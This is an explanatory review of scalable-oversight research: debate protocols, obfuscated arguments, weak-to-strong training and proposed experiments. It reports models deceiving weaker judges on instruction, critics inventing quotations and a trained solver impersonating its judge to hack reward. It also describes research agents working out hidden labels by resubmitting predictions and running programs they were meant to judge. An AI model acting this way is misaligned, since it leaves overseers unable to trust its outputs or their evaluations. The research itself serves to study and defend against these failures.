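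Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the factoring argument looks suspicious and that an honest debater might persuade the judge it is a strange way to test for primes. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart. One honest argument tree had about 30 nodes with less than half of it drawn. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to favour the honest side.

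They also give a rough recipe for building obfuscated arguments. Someone following it picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong. They then argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeat the process for the subclaim. In 2025, Barnes wrote that this recipe may well not work for every claim.

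Experts are vulnerable to arguments built to mislead because the reasons for their beliefs may not resemble any argument a non-expert could follow. A statistician may distrust a trial because they have seen hundreds like it, but to convince a lay judge they would have to replace that experience with a long chain of small steps. They may not know those steps well enough to spot a false one in someone else's version. The same problem can arise in amplification if a tree contains questions the model can't answer.

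Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Prover-estimator debate

The doubly-efficient debate protocols of 2023 avoid this problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument, which gives up much of the saving from splitting a question. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced another solution. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. Its opponent, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part is to be true.

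Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, revised the protocol after three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem. The revised version works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the question into subclaims. It also says whether the estimator's probability for the question is too high, too low or about right.
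3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. An agreed rule turns these into a new probability for the question. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses in proportion.
5. The prover picks the subclaim on which the estimator's probability seems most wrong, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim as the question.
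6. At the bottom of the tree, a human judge answers the last question, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the judge's answer.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the human's answer counts most. The prover can also earn a small reward at the start, with a chance equal to the probability that the estimator gave to the prover's answer.

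Suppose the prover claims that the huge number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. The estimator knows from the quick test that exactly one range contains a factor, so it gives each range a 90% chance of being empty and the number a 0% chance of being prime. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, before any scaling of the stakes. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

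The estimator has admitted that it doesn't know where the flaw is, and the prover can't profit from this unless it knows more.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a minimum average reward against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim and its tree is stable in a sense explained below. They also prove that for every prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computation, that keeps the prover's average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that answers wrongly therefore earns less.

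The second result holds only on average over many questions, so the prover may still win with a wrong answer on some of them. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so every split must be small. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Constructing it requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way.

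### How many parts have to fail?

Stability limits how much a small doubt about the parts can change the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it with a number, ρ (rho), that satisfies

chance that the whole changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part changes

The lower ρ is, the more stable the split. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that the weights in any set of subclaims whose failure would overturn the verdict add up to at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights of all the subclaims is ρ.

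| How the parts support the verdict | Failures needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 steps must be right | 1 | 20 |
| A majority of 30 trials must favour the drug, and 20 do | 5 | 4 |
| A majority of 99 trials must favour the drug, and 50 do | 1 | 50 |

In the second row, each of the 20 favourable trials needs a weight of only one fifth, because five of them must fail together. The tree for the stroke trial is closer to the first row. If the doctors could guess which patients would get the drug, the verdict would be unreliable even if the answers to the other questions were good.

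The protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If an honest prover has only a fragile argument, the estimator can defeat it by casting slight doubt on many steps. The protocol then loses a correct answer, but a dishonest prover still can't gain from a fragile argument. Losing correct answers is a real limitation, though. Barnes praised the mathematics but pointed out that the stability condition excludes arguments in which every step must hold, and thought the protocol did not solve the physics examples from 2020.

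*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The opponent can object that a split is too fragile, in which case whoever proposed the split loses. Otherwise, the opponent uses the weights to pick a subclaim at random, without needing to know which ones are false. If the main answer is wrong, this finds a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level.

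With three levels and a ρ of 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer, and about 190 debates catch it 95% of the time. With a ρ of 50, the guaranteed chance per debate is 1 in 125,000. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that any method that can learn about the parts only by asking the judge must ask a number of questions that grows in proportion to ρ to the power of *d*, where *d* is the number of levels. Using fewer questions would require another source of information, such as an opponent with a good sense of where the flaws are.

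Both proofs treat the judge's answer at a leaf as correct. They cover errors that nobody can find, but not errors that people examine and accept. Irving acknowledged in the discussion of the 2025 version that systematic human bias could make even a complete check of the tree go wrong.

### Measuring stability in expert arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs depend on every step, while scientific conclusions drawn from noisy evidence may not. An experiment to find out how many expert arguments are stable would have to measure at least four things.

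- Which failures overturn the verdict? Experts could look at different combinations of answers to the parts and say whether they would keep their verdict. A node with six yes-or-no parts has only 64 combinations, so they could go through them all. Experimenters could then calculate ρ for each node.
- Can experts build a more stable tree for the same verdict? One is enough, so researchers should ask several experts to rebuild a fragile argument before deciding that the verdict has no stable one. Barnes thought that the honest debaters of 2020 might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.
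- Can the author answer every subclaim? An expert may be sure of a verdict but unable to answer some of the questions that a non-expert would need to have settled. Held-out experts could grade these answers.
- Can judges tell whether pieces of evidence are independent? Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that enough independent evidence made a stable argument possible in the original version, but they left open how often people can find such evidence or recognise it.

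Some expert judgements may offer very little independent evidence for a non-expert to check. The researcher Jacob Pfau proposed testing debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau thought it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

The first attempt to train prover-estimator debate could not test obfuscation because it had no set of trees with hidden flaws. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the QuALITY story questions. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed. A sample debate from a larger model contained subclaims that had little to do with the claims above them. Training failed even without deliberate deception. Guan and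 Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, but the models were also small and the trees shallow.

### The same questions, with honest and dishonest authors

A direct test would give two authors the same questions. The honest author builds a tree for the right answer, and the dishonest author builds one for a wrong answer. Both have the same model, time, format and length limit. Judges check the parts without knowing which author wrote them. Experimenters compare the judges' accuracy on the two sets of trees. They need both figures because a judge who rejects everything would score perfectly on the dishonest trees.

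A third set of trees, in which an honest author reached a wrong answer, would show how much harm comes from the intent to mislead. If judges reject 85% of those but only 50% of the dishonest ones, deception has lowered the rejection rate by 35 percentage points. Without this set, experimenters couldn't tell whether judges are easy to fool or just bad at finding mistakes.

Parts of this design already exist. Ought's expert argued for both true and false claims about film reviews. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) includes instructions for a "helpful" author to solve a mathematics problem clearly and correctly, and for a "sneaky" one to write an equally clear solution with a wrong answer.

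Zhang and colleagues tested deception on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that its judge was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs (9.1%), a difference that could easily be chance. The rates are encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues warn that they cover only two strategies. A model that is only instructed to deceive may be much less dangerous than one trained on thousands of attempts to deceive the same judge.

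The experiment should also measure whether an honest opponent can find the flaw. Barnes hoped that some large, fragile arguments could still be trustworthy if the debaters would know which subtree contained a flaw if there were one. Suppose that half of all trees are sound, and that an opponent finds the flaw in 90% of the unsound ones and never reports a false one. When this opponent finds nothing, the chance that the tree is sound rises from 50% to

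0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%

If the opponent finds only 2% of flaws, its silence raises the chance that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.5%. Researchers should measure this rate on flaws placed by dishonest authors, since randomly placed flaws are likely to be easier to find.

Irving thought the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and testing whether a method reaches the right answer very reliably. An experiment that looks only for a statistically significant improvement needs many cases, which encourages researchers to keep each one inexpensive and shallow.

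### Does telling the truth pay?

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* turns the comparison between honest and dishonest authors into a score. For each question, an AI system argues for the true answer before a judge and then, in a separate run, argues for the false one. The agent score difference is

agent score difference = log(*p* true) − log(*p* false)

Here *p* true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and *p* false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6) ≈ 0.29. A positive score means that the system gets more reward for telling the truth than for lying, and a negative score means the opposite.

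In this example, the judge believes the system both times. If the system argued for each answer half the time, the judge would be right only 50% of the time, even though the method rewards honesty. Conversely, a judge who believes everything produces an agent score difference of zero, but will be very accurate if the system happens to be truthful, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more than 90% of the time in a small test.

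The benchmark paper reports a test of the score on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the systems that argued had a calculator. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than having the judge decide without hearing any arguments, so talking to the judge seems to have helped the liar more than the truth-teller. The experiment was small, and its liars were models instructed to lie.

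If dishonest answers score higher than honest ones on one question in ten, a system that can recognise those questions will learn to lie on them, even though honest answers score higher on average. An experiment with honest and dishonest authors should therefore report the share of questions on which the dishonest tree scored higher.

### When the debaters train against the judge

In a newer Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models have time to learn a judge's weaknesses. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking happens when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model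 that did not change during training.

In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model that wrote the solution also acted as a critic and wrote a critique, which the judge read before deciding. The critic's reward rose as the solver's fell. A third version rewarded the model for matching the correct answers, to show what training could achieve without a fallible judge.

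The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training with the correct answers. Debate thus recovered about 45% of the gap, measured from the baseline rather than from the weak judge's own accuracy. Debate's peak was only two points higher than the baseline's, but its stability after the peak matters more. As training continued, the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Debate's accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely correlated with the truth as before. This is a considerable advantage because developers without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

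By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline model's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and the judge's analysis was becoming shorter and more superficial. Asking for numbered steps instead of adding a critic made accuracy peak lower and then fall quickly. A list of steps isn't a full decomposition tree, but the result suggests that dividing an argument into parts gives little protection by itself.

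The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. They restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, but acknowledge that this can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

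With a weaker judge, even a critic with a word limit often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply helped the judge stay accurate. Instructions to be honest did not last through training. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did so because attacking them earned more reward. Solvers told to give wrong answers also stopped following their instructions and learned to solve the problems correctly, since that was the easier way to win.

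In a separate test, the critic trained with the correct answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. So a critic that correctly recognises a wrong argument may still fail to convince the judge.

This study is good evidence that an opponent can help keep a judge accurate while a model is training to win. It is much weaker evidence about decomposition, because the judge read the whole solution and scored only the final answer. To test the fifth condition under similar pressure, researchers could train a dishonest author against one group of judges, then measure how accurately new judges check the parts of its trees at several stages of training. If their accuracy keeps falling, a good result from the first stage would be little evidence that the method would work in use.

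## How does weak-to-strong training manage without checkable parts?

The five conditions all concern judges who check parts of an answer. Weak-to-strong training needs none of them, because its supervisors give only an overall verdict on each answer. Its success depends on what the strong model had already learned and on what it learns from labels that contain mistakes.

### Two lessons from the same labels

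Suppose the junior reader labels thousands of clinical trials as convincing or unconvincing and gets 80% of them right. Burns and colleagues describe two possible outcomes of training a strong model on such labels.

In the first, training on the labels gets the model to use an ability it already has from pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text, so its verdicts become better than the junior reader's.

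In the second, the model learns to predict what the junior reader would say, including the mistakes. Training encourages this because a perfect copy of the reader matches every label, while a perfect judge of trials matches only 80% of them. With unlimited training data, simple training on the labels should produce an exact copy of the reader, which would recover none of the gap.

The model's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the reader makes. If they are random slips, the model can't predict them, so its best guess at each label is the right answer and it could reach 100% accuracy. But if all the mistakes come from never noticing when more patients leave one group than the other, the model can learn to ignore missing patients too. It would then be right 80% of the time, like the reader. Burns and colleagues tried different kinds of artificial mistakes, and the strong model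 did better when the mistakes were harder to imitate.

### The first experiments

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used small models in place of human supervisors. For each task, they trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on the small model's labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to show how well it could do with them. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

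| Task | Share of the gap recovered by simple training | Share recovered by improved methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | More than 20% with very weak supervisors, often more than 50% for the largest models | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Higher, especially for larger models |
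| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% | 30–40%, but only with correct labels to show when to stop training |

On the language questions, the improved method rewarded the strong model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, it helped to train a series of models, each slightly larger than its supervisor.

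The poor result on ChatGPT replies is a concern because that task is the closest of the three to real use, where developers train assistants with models that predict human preferences. On this task, training on the weak model's labels brought out little of the strong model's ability.

In the experiments, the strong models copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A model that always gave the right answer would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but the strong models often agreed more than that. When the supervisor was much weaker, the strong model's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. On the language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. Larger models copied fewer mistakes, which is encouraging.

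Burns and colleagues also found more direct evidence that imperfect labels can draw out what a model knows. They trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from a model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the model had trained on the weak labels and 78% afterwards, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels. It was also noticeably more accurate than the model's own answers, so some of the model's knowledge wasn't reaching those answers.

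Burns and colleagues gave two main reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy a human supervisor more readily than the models in the study copied a small model. The models in the study had also probably seen people answer similar questions during pretraining, whereas nobody has written down answers to questions beyond human ability. An image experiment partly addressed the second concern. AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised models that had learned from unlabelled images, and those models still clearly outperformed it.

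### Where it works now, and where it fails

Later studies have found the same effect with other models and tried to strengthen it. In one test in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, simple training raised accuracy on science questions from the supervisor's 83.8% to 88.1%. Using the weak labels selectively raised it to 90.7%, against a ceiling of 93.4%, so the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that was recovered rose from 45% to 72%. But when EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried a range of methods, only the one that rewards confidence showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

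Whether weak-to-strong training works can also depend on the form of the labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tested this on mathematics problems. When the supervisor supplied its written working, the strong model solved 27.2% of one set of problems, compared with 23.8% for the supervisor and a ceiling of 33.2%. When the supervisor supplied only final answers, the strong model did worse than its supervisor. Reasoning steps can evidently help a model learn even if nobody checks them.

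Supervisors who are unfamiliar with the material cause a more serious problem. A radiologist, for example, may misread scans from a new type of machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, imitated this by training a weak model on ordinary photographs and having it label distorted ones. For 11 of the 19 types of distortion, the strong model trained on those labels ended up less accurate than its supervisor. The same could happen in the intended use of weak-to-strong training, where people would often be labelling work unlike anything they had learned to judge.

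Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy that uses several weak supervisors. The strong model first learns from examples on which they all agree, and then learns how much to trust each one. In tests on images, text and human preferences, this beat the best alternative by 33% to 57%. The strong model usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without being told which one that was. But the supervisors may agree on some examples because they share a misconception, a problem that also limits voting in a decomposition tree.

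In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods. The task was again to predict which chat reply people would prefer. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and its supervisor had half a billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five days and about $18,000 of computing.

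One of the agents' methods, which recovered 75%, uses the strong model's knowledge to filter that model's training labels. It measures how well each weak label fits the strong model's internal representation of the examples, for instance by checking whether similar examples have the same label. It then trains the strong model on only the half of the labels that fit best.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks they had not used to develop it. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, and think a different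 way of questioning it might work.

### Checking the result without correct labels

All these experiments measured success with correct labels, but weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where nobody has them. Without correct labels, developers can't calculate the share of the gap recovered or see when accuracy starts to fall during training.

Comparing the model with its supervisor doesn't solve this. Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and the model disagrees with it on 20%. The model is right on every question if each disagreement corrects a mistake, but on only 60% if each one is a new mistake. The supervisor can't tell these cases apart, because it would mark the model wrong on every disagreement.

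The automated research shows how easily correct labels can leak into an experiment. Wen and colleagues removed the labels from the agents' workspaces but let the agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the labels still guided the search. Some agents changed a single prediction, resubmitted the set and worked out the correct label from the change in the score. On the programming task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to be judging, which made both the supervisor and the strong model unnecessary. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Testing the methods on new tasks gives some protection, but the search that produced the 97% still relied on feedback that would be unavailable in real use.

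Bowkis and colleagues argue that there are two ways to validate this kind of training. One is a theory good enough to predict how a model will generalise from what it trained on to the task that matters. The other is a way to evaluate performance on that task directly.

The theory is still at an early stage. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that success depends heavily on how accurate the supervisor is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and warns against training for too long. It also proves that, for some tasks and under certain assumptions, the strong model beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. If those assumptions held, developers could measure the improvement without any correct labels. But the example of the yes-or-no questions shows how wrong developers could be if the assumptions failed, so they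 would need other evidence that the assumptions hold for a new kind of expert judgement.

Burns and colleagues suggest looking for signs of success that need no labels, such as whether the model answers related questions consistently. Inconsistent answers would be a bad sign, but consistency is weak evidence of success because a model that had learned to predict the junior reader's verdicts could also be perfectly consistent.

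Bowkis and colleagues suggest scalable oversight for direct evaluation, including methods that split a task into parts. They note that using oversight only to check how well a model generalises from training on an easier task may be more efficient than using it for all the training. Checkable parts may therefore still be needed to check whether weak-to-strong training has worked, though people could check a sample of the model's answers instead of supervising every training example. But if expert judgement in some field doesn't split into parts, this check isn't available either.

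### Does debate produce better labels?

The approaches can also compete more directly, since a weak judge can use debate to produce labels. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how much debate improves the judge's labels, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a program could mark.

A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, read it and chose whether to agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. The judge could see the problem and the whole solution, so the critic couldn't help by revealing a hidden text. The experiment had four main arms:

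- the judge saw only the solution
- the proposer also defended its solution (consultancy)
- the judge saw the solution and the critic's opening statement
- the proposer and the critic also argued over further turns (debate)

The first arm's labels are the closest to those in ordinary weak-to-strong training. Consultancy is fairer here than in many earlier experiments because the proposer defends its own solution rather than an assigned wrong answer.

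Elasky and colleagues scored how well the judge recognised right solutions and how well it recognised wrong ones, then averaged the two scores. The table shows how many points debate added to that average compared with consultancy. The researchers also reviewed debates that the judge had decided correctly, and the last column shows how often the judge had done its own checking in them.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking |
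|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In these three pairings, debate lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points. Accepting a wrong solution is the more harmful kind of mistake in training because it rewards the model for producing that solution.

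Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two rows. The debater was better than the judge at solving problems in all five pairings, so that advantage alone is not enough for debate to help. Elasky and colleagues present the two conditions as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings.

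A good objection gave the judge something small to check, such as an input that would make the program fail, so in that sense debate worked by finding one checkable part. Further turns of argument made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict without them at least 94% of the time. A critic of a clinical trial can point to missing patients, but nobody can run the trial the way a judge can trace a program.

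Readers of a post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, pointed out that a judge's score could change simply because debate made it accept more or fewer solutions overall. The researchers acknowledged this and repeated the analysis in two other ways, both of which still favoured debate. The post also reports that, for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop may reflect harder questions, but these judges evidently relied on the critic a good deal.

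Elasky and colleagues didn't train a model on the labels, so their experiment can't show whether debate would beat weak-to-strong training. More accurate labels don't always produce a better model. In the junior reader example, a model trained on labels that are right 80% of the time could still give perfect verdicts if the mistakes are random. With labels that are right 90% of the time, the model could be right only 90% of the time if all the mistakes follow a pattern it can learn.

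Kenton and colleagues did train models in their mathematics study, which allows a rough comparison of training with and without debate. The weak judge solved 66.7% of the new problems itself. Training on the judge's unaided verdicts recovered 56% of the gap between that score and the accuracy reached by training with correct answers, while training with debate recovered 76%. These percentages are based on the best scores during training, and the difference grew as training continued.

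However, the judge in that study marked the model's own solutions, so the model could learn which wrong solutions the judge would accept. The supervisor in the experiments by Burns and colleagues finished labelling before the strong model began to train, so the model had no such opportunity. The comparison may therefore overstate debate's advantage over ordinary weak-to-strong training. The debate study also suggests that a single good critique may be less useful in training than in labelling. In preliminary tests, critics that did not train alongside the solver led to results no better than the unaided judge's.

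### Debate first, then training

Developers can combine the two by training a strong model on labels that a weak supervisor produced with the help of debate. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an early version of this. Two models argue for and against an answer to a science question over several rounds, then a weak model reads their final arguments and labels the answer.

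Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also trained the weak model to make use of the arguments. Their method has three steps:

1. Copies of the strong model debate the answers to a set of questions.
2. Several weak models train on correct labels for those questions, with the debates as extra context.
3. The weak models together label new questions, and the strong model trains on these labels.

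Weak-to-strong training with debate worked better than training without it on the language questions from Burns and colleagues. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also reports that debate beat other ways of assisting the weak models, and that combining several weak models worked better when each had read a different debate. If all the weak models read the same debate, a persuasive false argument could presumably mislead all of them.

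The weak models learned when to believe the debaters by training on questions with correct labels. For expert work that nobody can label, they would have to apply what they learned on easier questions. Combining debate with weak-to-strong training could reduce mistakes in the weak models' labels, but developers would still need to know how the strong model generalises from those labels.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

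Some questions may not split into parts and may also be too broad for any one expert to answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose dividing the possible answers among specialists instead of dividing the reasoning. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still rule out heart disease.

Suppose an AI system chooses among four diagnoses, each from a different field. For each patient, the researchers pick one of the four fields at random and ask a specialist in it whether that field's diagnosis is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the right answer, and if not, they have ruled out one wrong answer.

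They can use the ruled-out answers to estimate how often the AI system is right. A correct system always avoids the ruled-out answer. A system that is wrong has chosen one of three wrong diagnoses, so it still avoids the ruled-out one two thirds of the time. With *K* possible answers, the estimate is

accuracy = (*K* − 1) × share of ruled-out answers avoided − (*K* − 2)

If the system avoids the ruled-out diagnosis for 90% of the patients, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%, and no specialist has had to solve a whole case.

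A ruled-out answer gives less information than a correct one, so researchers need more of them. To match the precision of an estimate from *n* correct answers, they need *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2) ÷ accuracy) ruled-out answers, where *K* is the number of possible answers to each question. For a system that is right 70% of the time, replacing 100 correct answers takes about 390 ruled-out ones when there are four possible answers, and about 1,240 when there are ten.

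The method also magnifies specialists' mistakes. For example, if there were four possible answers and each specialist wrongly rejected 5% of the cases in their field, the estimate for this system would fall from 70% to about 67%. Collecting more cases would not correct this error.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial questions, among others. They also used the estimate, instead of a score based on correct answers, to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents improved. The method could therefore help validate weak-to-strong training in fields where no expert can give the full answer but many can recognise a wrong one.

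The method still needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one, and specialists whose fields match the items on the list. Medical diagnosis meets these requirements quite well. The verdict on the stroke trial doesn't, because it has only two possible answers, and anyone who can rule one out has already reached the verdict.

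## Which results would favour debate and amplification over weak-to-strong training?

Researchers have mostly tested debate, decomposition and weak-to-strong training on different questions, with different judges and models, so the existing scores can't rank them. Ansh argues in *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* that researchers should treat these approaches as one line of research and compare every method from one side with a baseline from the other. This was hard when Ansh wrote, because weak-to-strong experiments were most interesting when the supervisor was far weaker than the model, and a language model that weak couldn't follow a debate. Human non-experts can follow one, and today's models can answer far more questions than they can on most specialist subjects.

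### One experiment with five sources of labels

Each question could be whether a clinical trial report justifies its claim that a drug works. Researchers recruit people without statistical training and randomly assign each person to only one arm, because judging debates might change how someone reads later reports. Every arm produces yes-or-no labels for the same reports.

| Source of labels | What happens | What it represents |
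|---|---|---|
| Unaided non-experts | A person reads the report and answers | Ordinary weak-to-strong training |
| Debate | Two copies of the strong model argue, and a person who can read the report decides | Debate |
| Parts with full context | People judge the nodes of a tree, each with the whole report to hand | Decomposition with no limit on reading |
| Parts with limited context | People judge the same nodes, each seeing only the material for one node | Amplification |
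| Experts | A panel of statisticians answers | The ceiling |

A separate copy of the strong model then trains on each set of labels and answers the question for new reports. A held-out panel of experts, different from the one that supplied the expert labels, scores both the labels and the trained models' answers. Using the same panel would inflate the ceiling by rewarding answers that match that panel's quirks. How often the two panels agree also shows how high any method could reasonably score.

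All the non-expert arms involve weak-to-strong training, since each copy learns from imperfect labels. The experiment therefore measures what debate or decomposition adds to that training. Burns and colleagues noted that their set-up could be used for this kind of comparison.

The result could depend partly on how well the debaters argue. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that model judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training consultants to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy. An experiment that gives its debaters instructions but no training may therefore underestimate how much debate can help.

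All arms also need the same rule for when to stop training, and that rule can't use expert answers. EleutherAI points out that a strong model can eventually fit its supervisor's errors, after which its accuracy falls. If researchers use expert answers to pick the point in training when each copy is most accurate, they hide this fall and give the most help to the arms where it is largest. Researchers should also set aside some questions until they have finished adjusting their methods. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct answers many times during the project, but kept back their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

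The strong model writes one tree of subquestions for each report, and both part-by-part arms use it, so only the context differs between them. This simplifies amplification, where a person chooses the subquestions and the model retrains over many rounds, but one round can show whether the model would have anything to learn from.

Two additions help explain the scores. First, experts grade a sample of nodes for local correctness and then for true correctness. Second, in the part-by-part arms, dishonest authors also write trees for wrong answers, and judges aren't told whether a tree supports a right or wrong answer. Debate doesn't need the second addition because one side always argues for the wrong answer.

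Dishonest authors make the test harder for decomposition but don't affect the unaided labels. If decomposition holds up against them, that doesn't show it is better than weak-to-strong training, which wasn't tested against them. The equivalent for weak-to-strong training would be an untrustworthy strong model. Ansh describes a test in which a red team produces copies of the model that try to undermine a method, and the method's designers have to use those copies. For example, the red team might train a copy to give honest verdicts only on reports that people can check. Ansh expects that some oversight methods could pass such a test and no weak-to-strong method could, but also thinks it is probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong methods. Researchers should report results with and without this test.

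### What the same labour buys

Good labels take longer to produce. Suppose each arm gets 1,000 hours of non-experts' time. The unaided arm would produce 6,000 labels at 10 minutes each, debate 2,000 at 30 minutes each, trees with full context 1,000 at an hour each, and trees with limited context 1,500 at 40 minutes each. (All these times are invented.)

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, show how much this trade-off can matter. They trained a strong model on cheap labels from a small model, then on correct labels, and assumed that a correct label cost ten times as much as a cheap one. When the budget could buy at most 64 correct labels, buying only cheap labels worked best. A mixture worked best when it could buy 256 to 512 correct labels, and when it could buy 1,024 or more, it was generally best to spend most or all of the money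 on correct labels.

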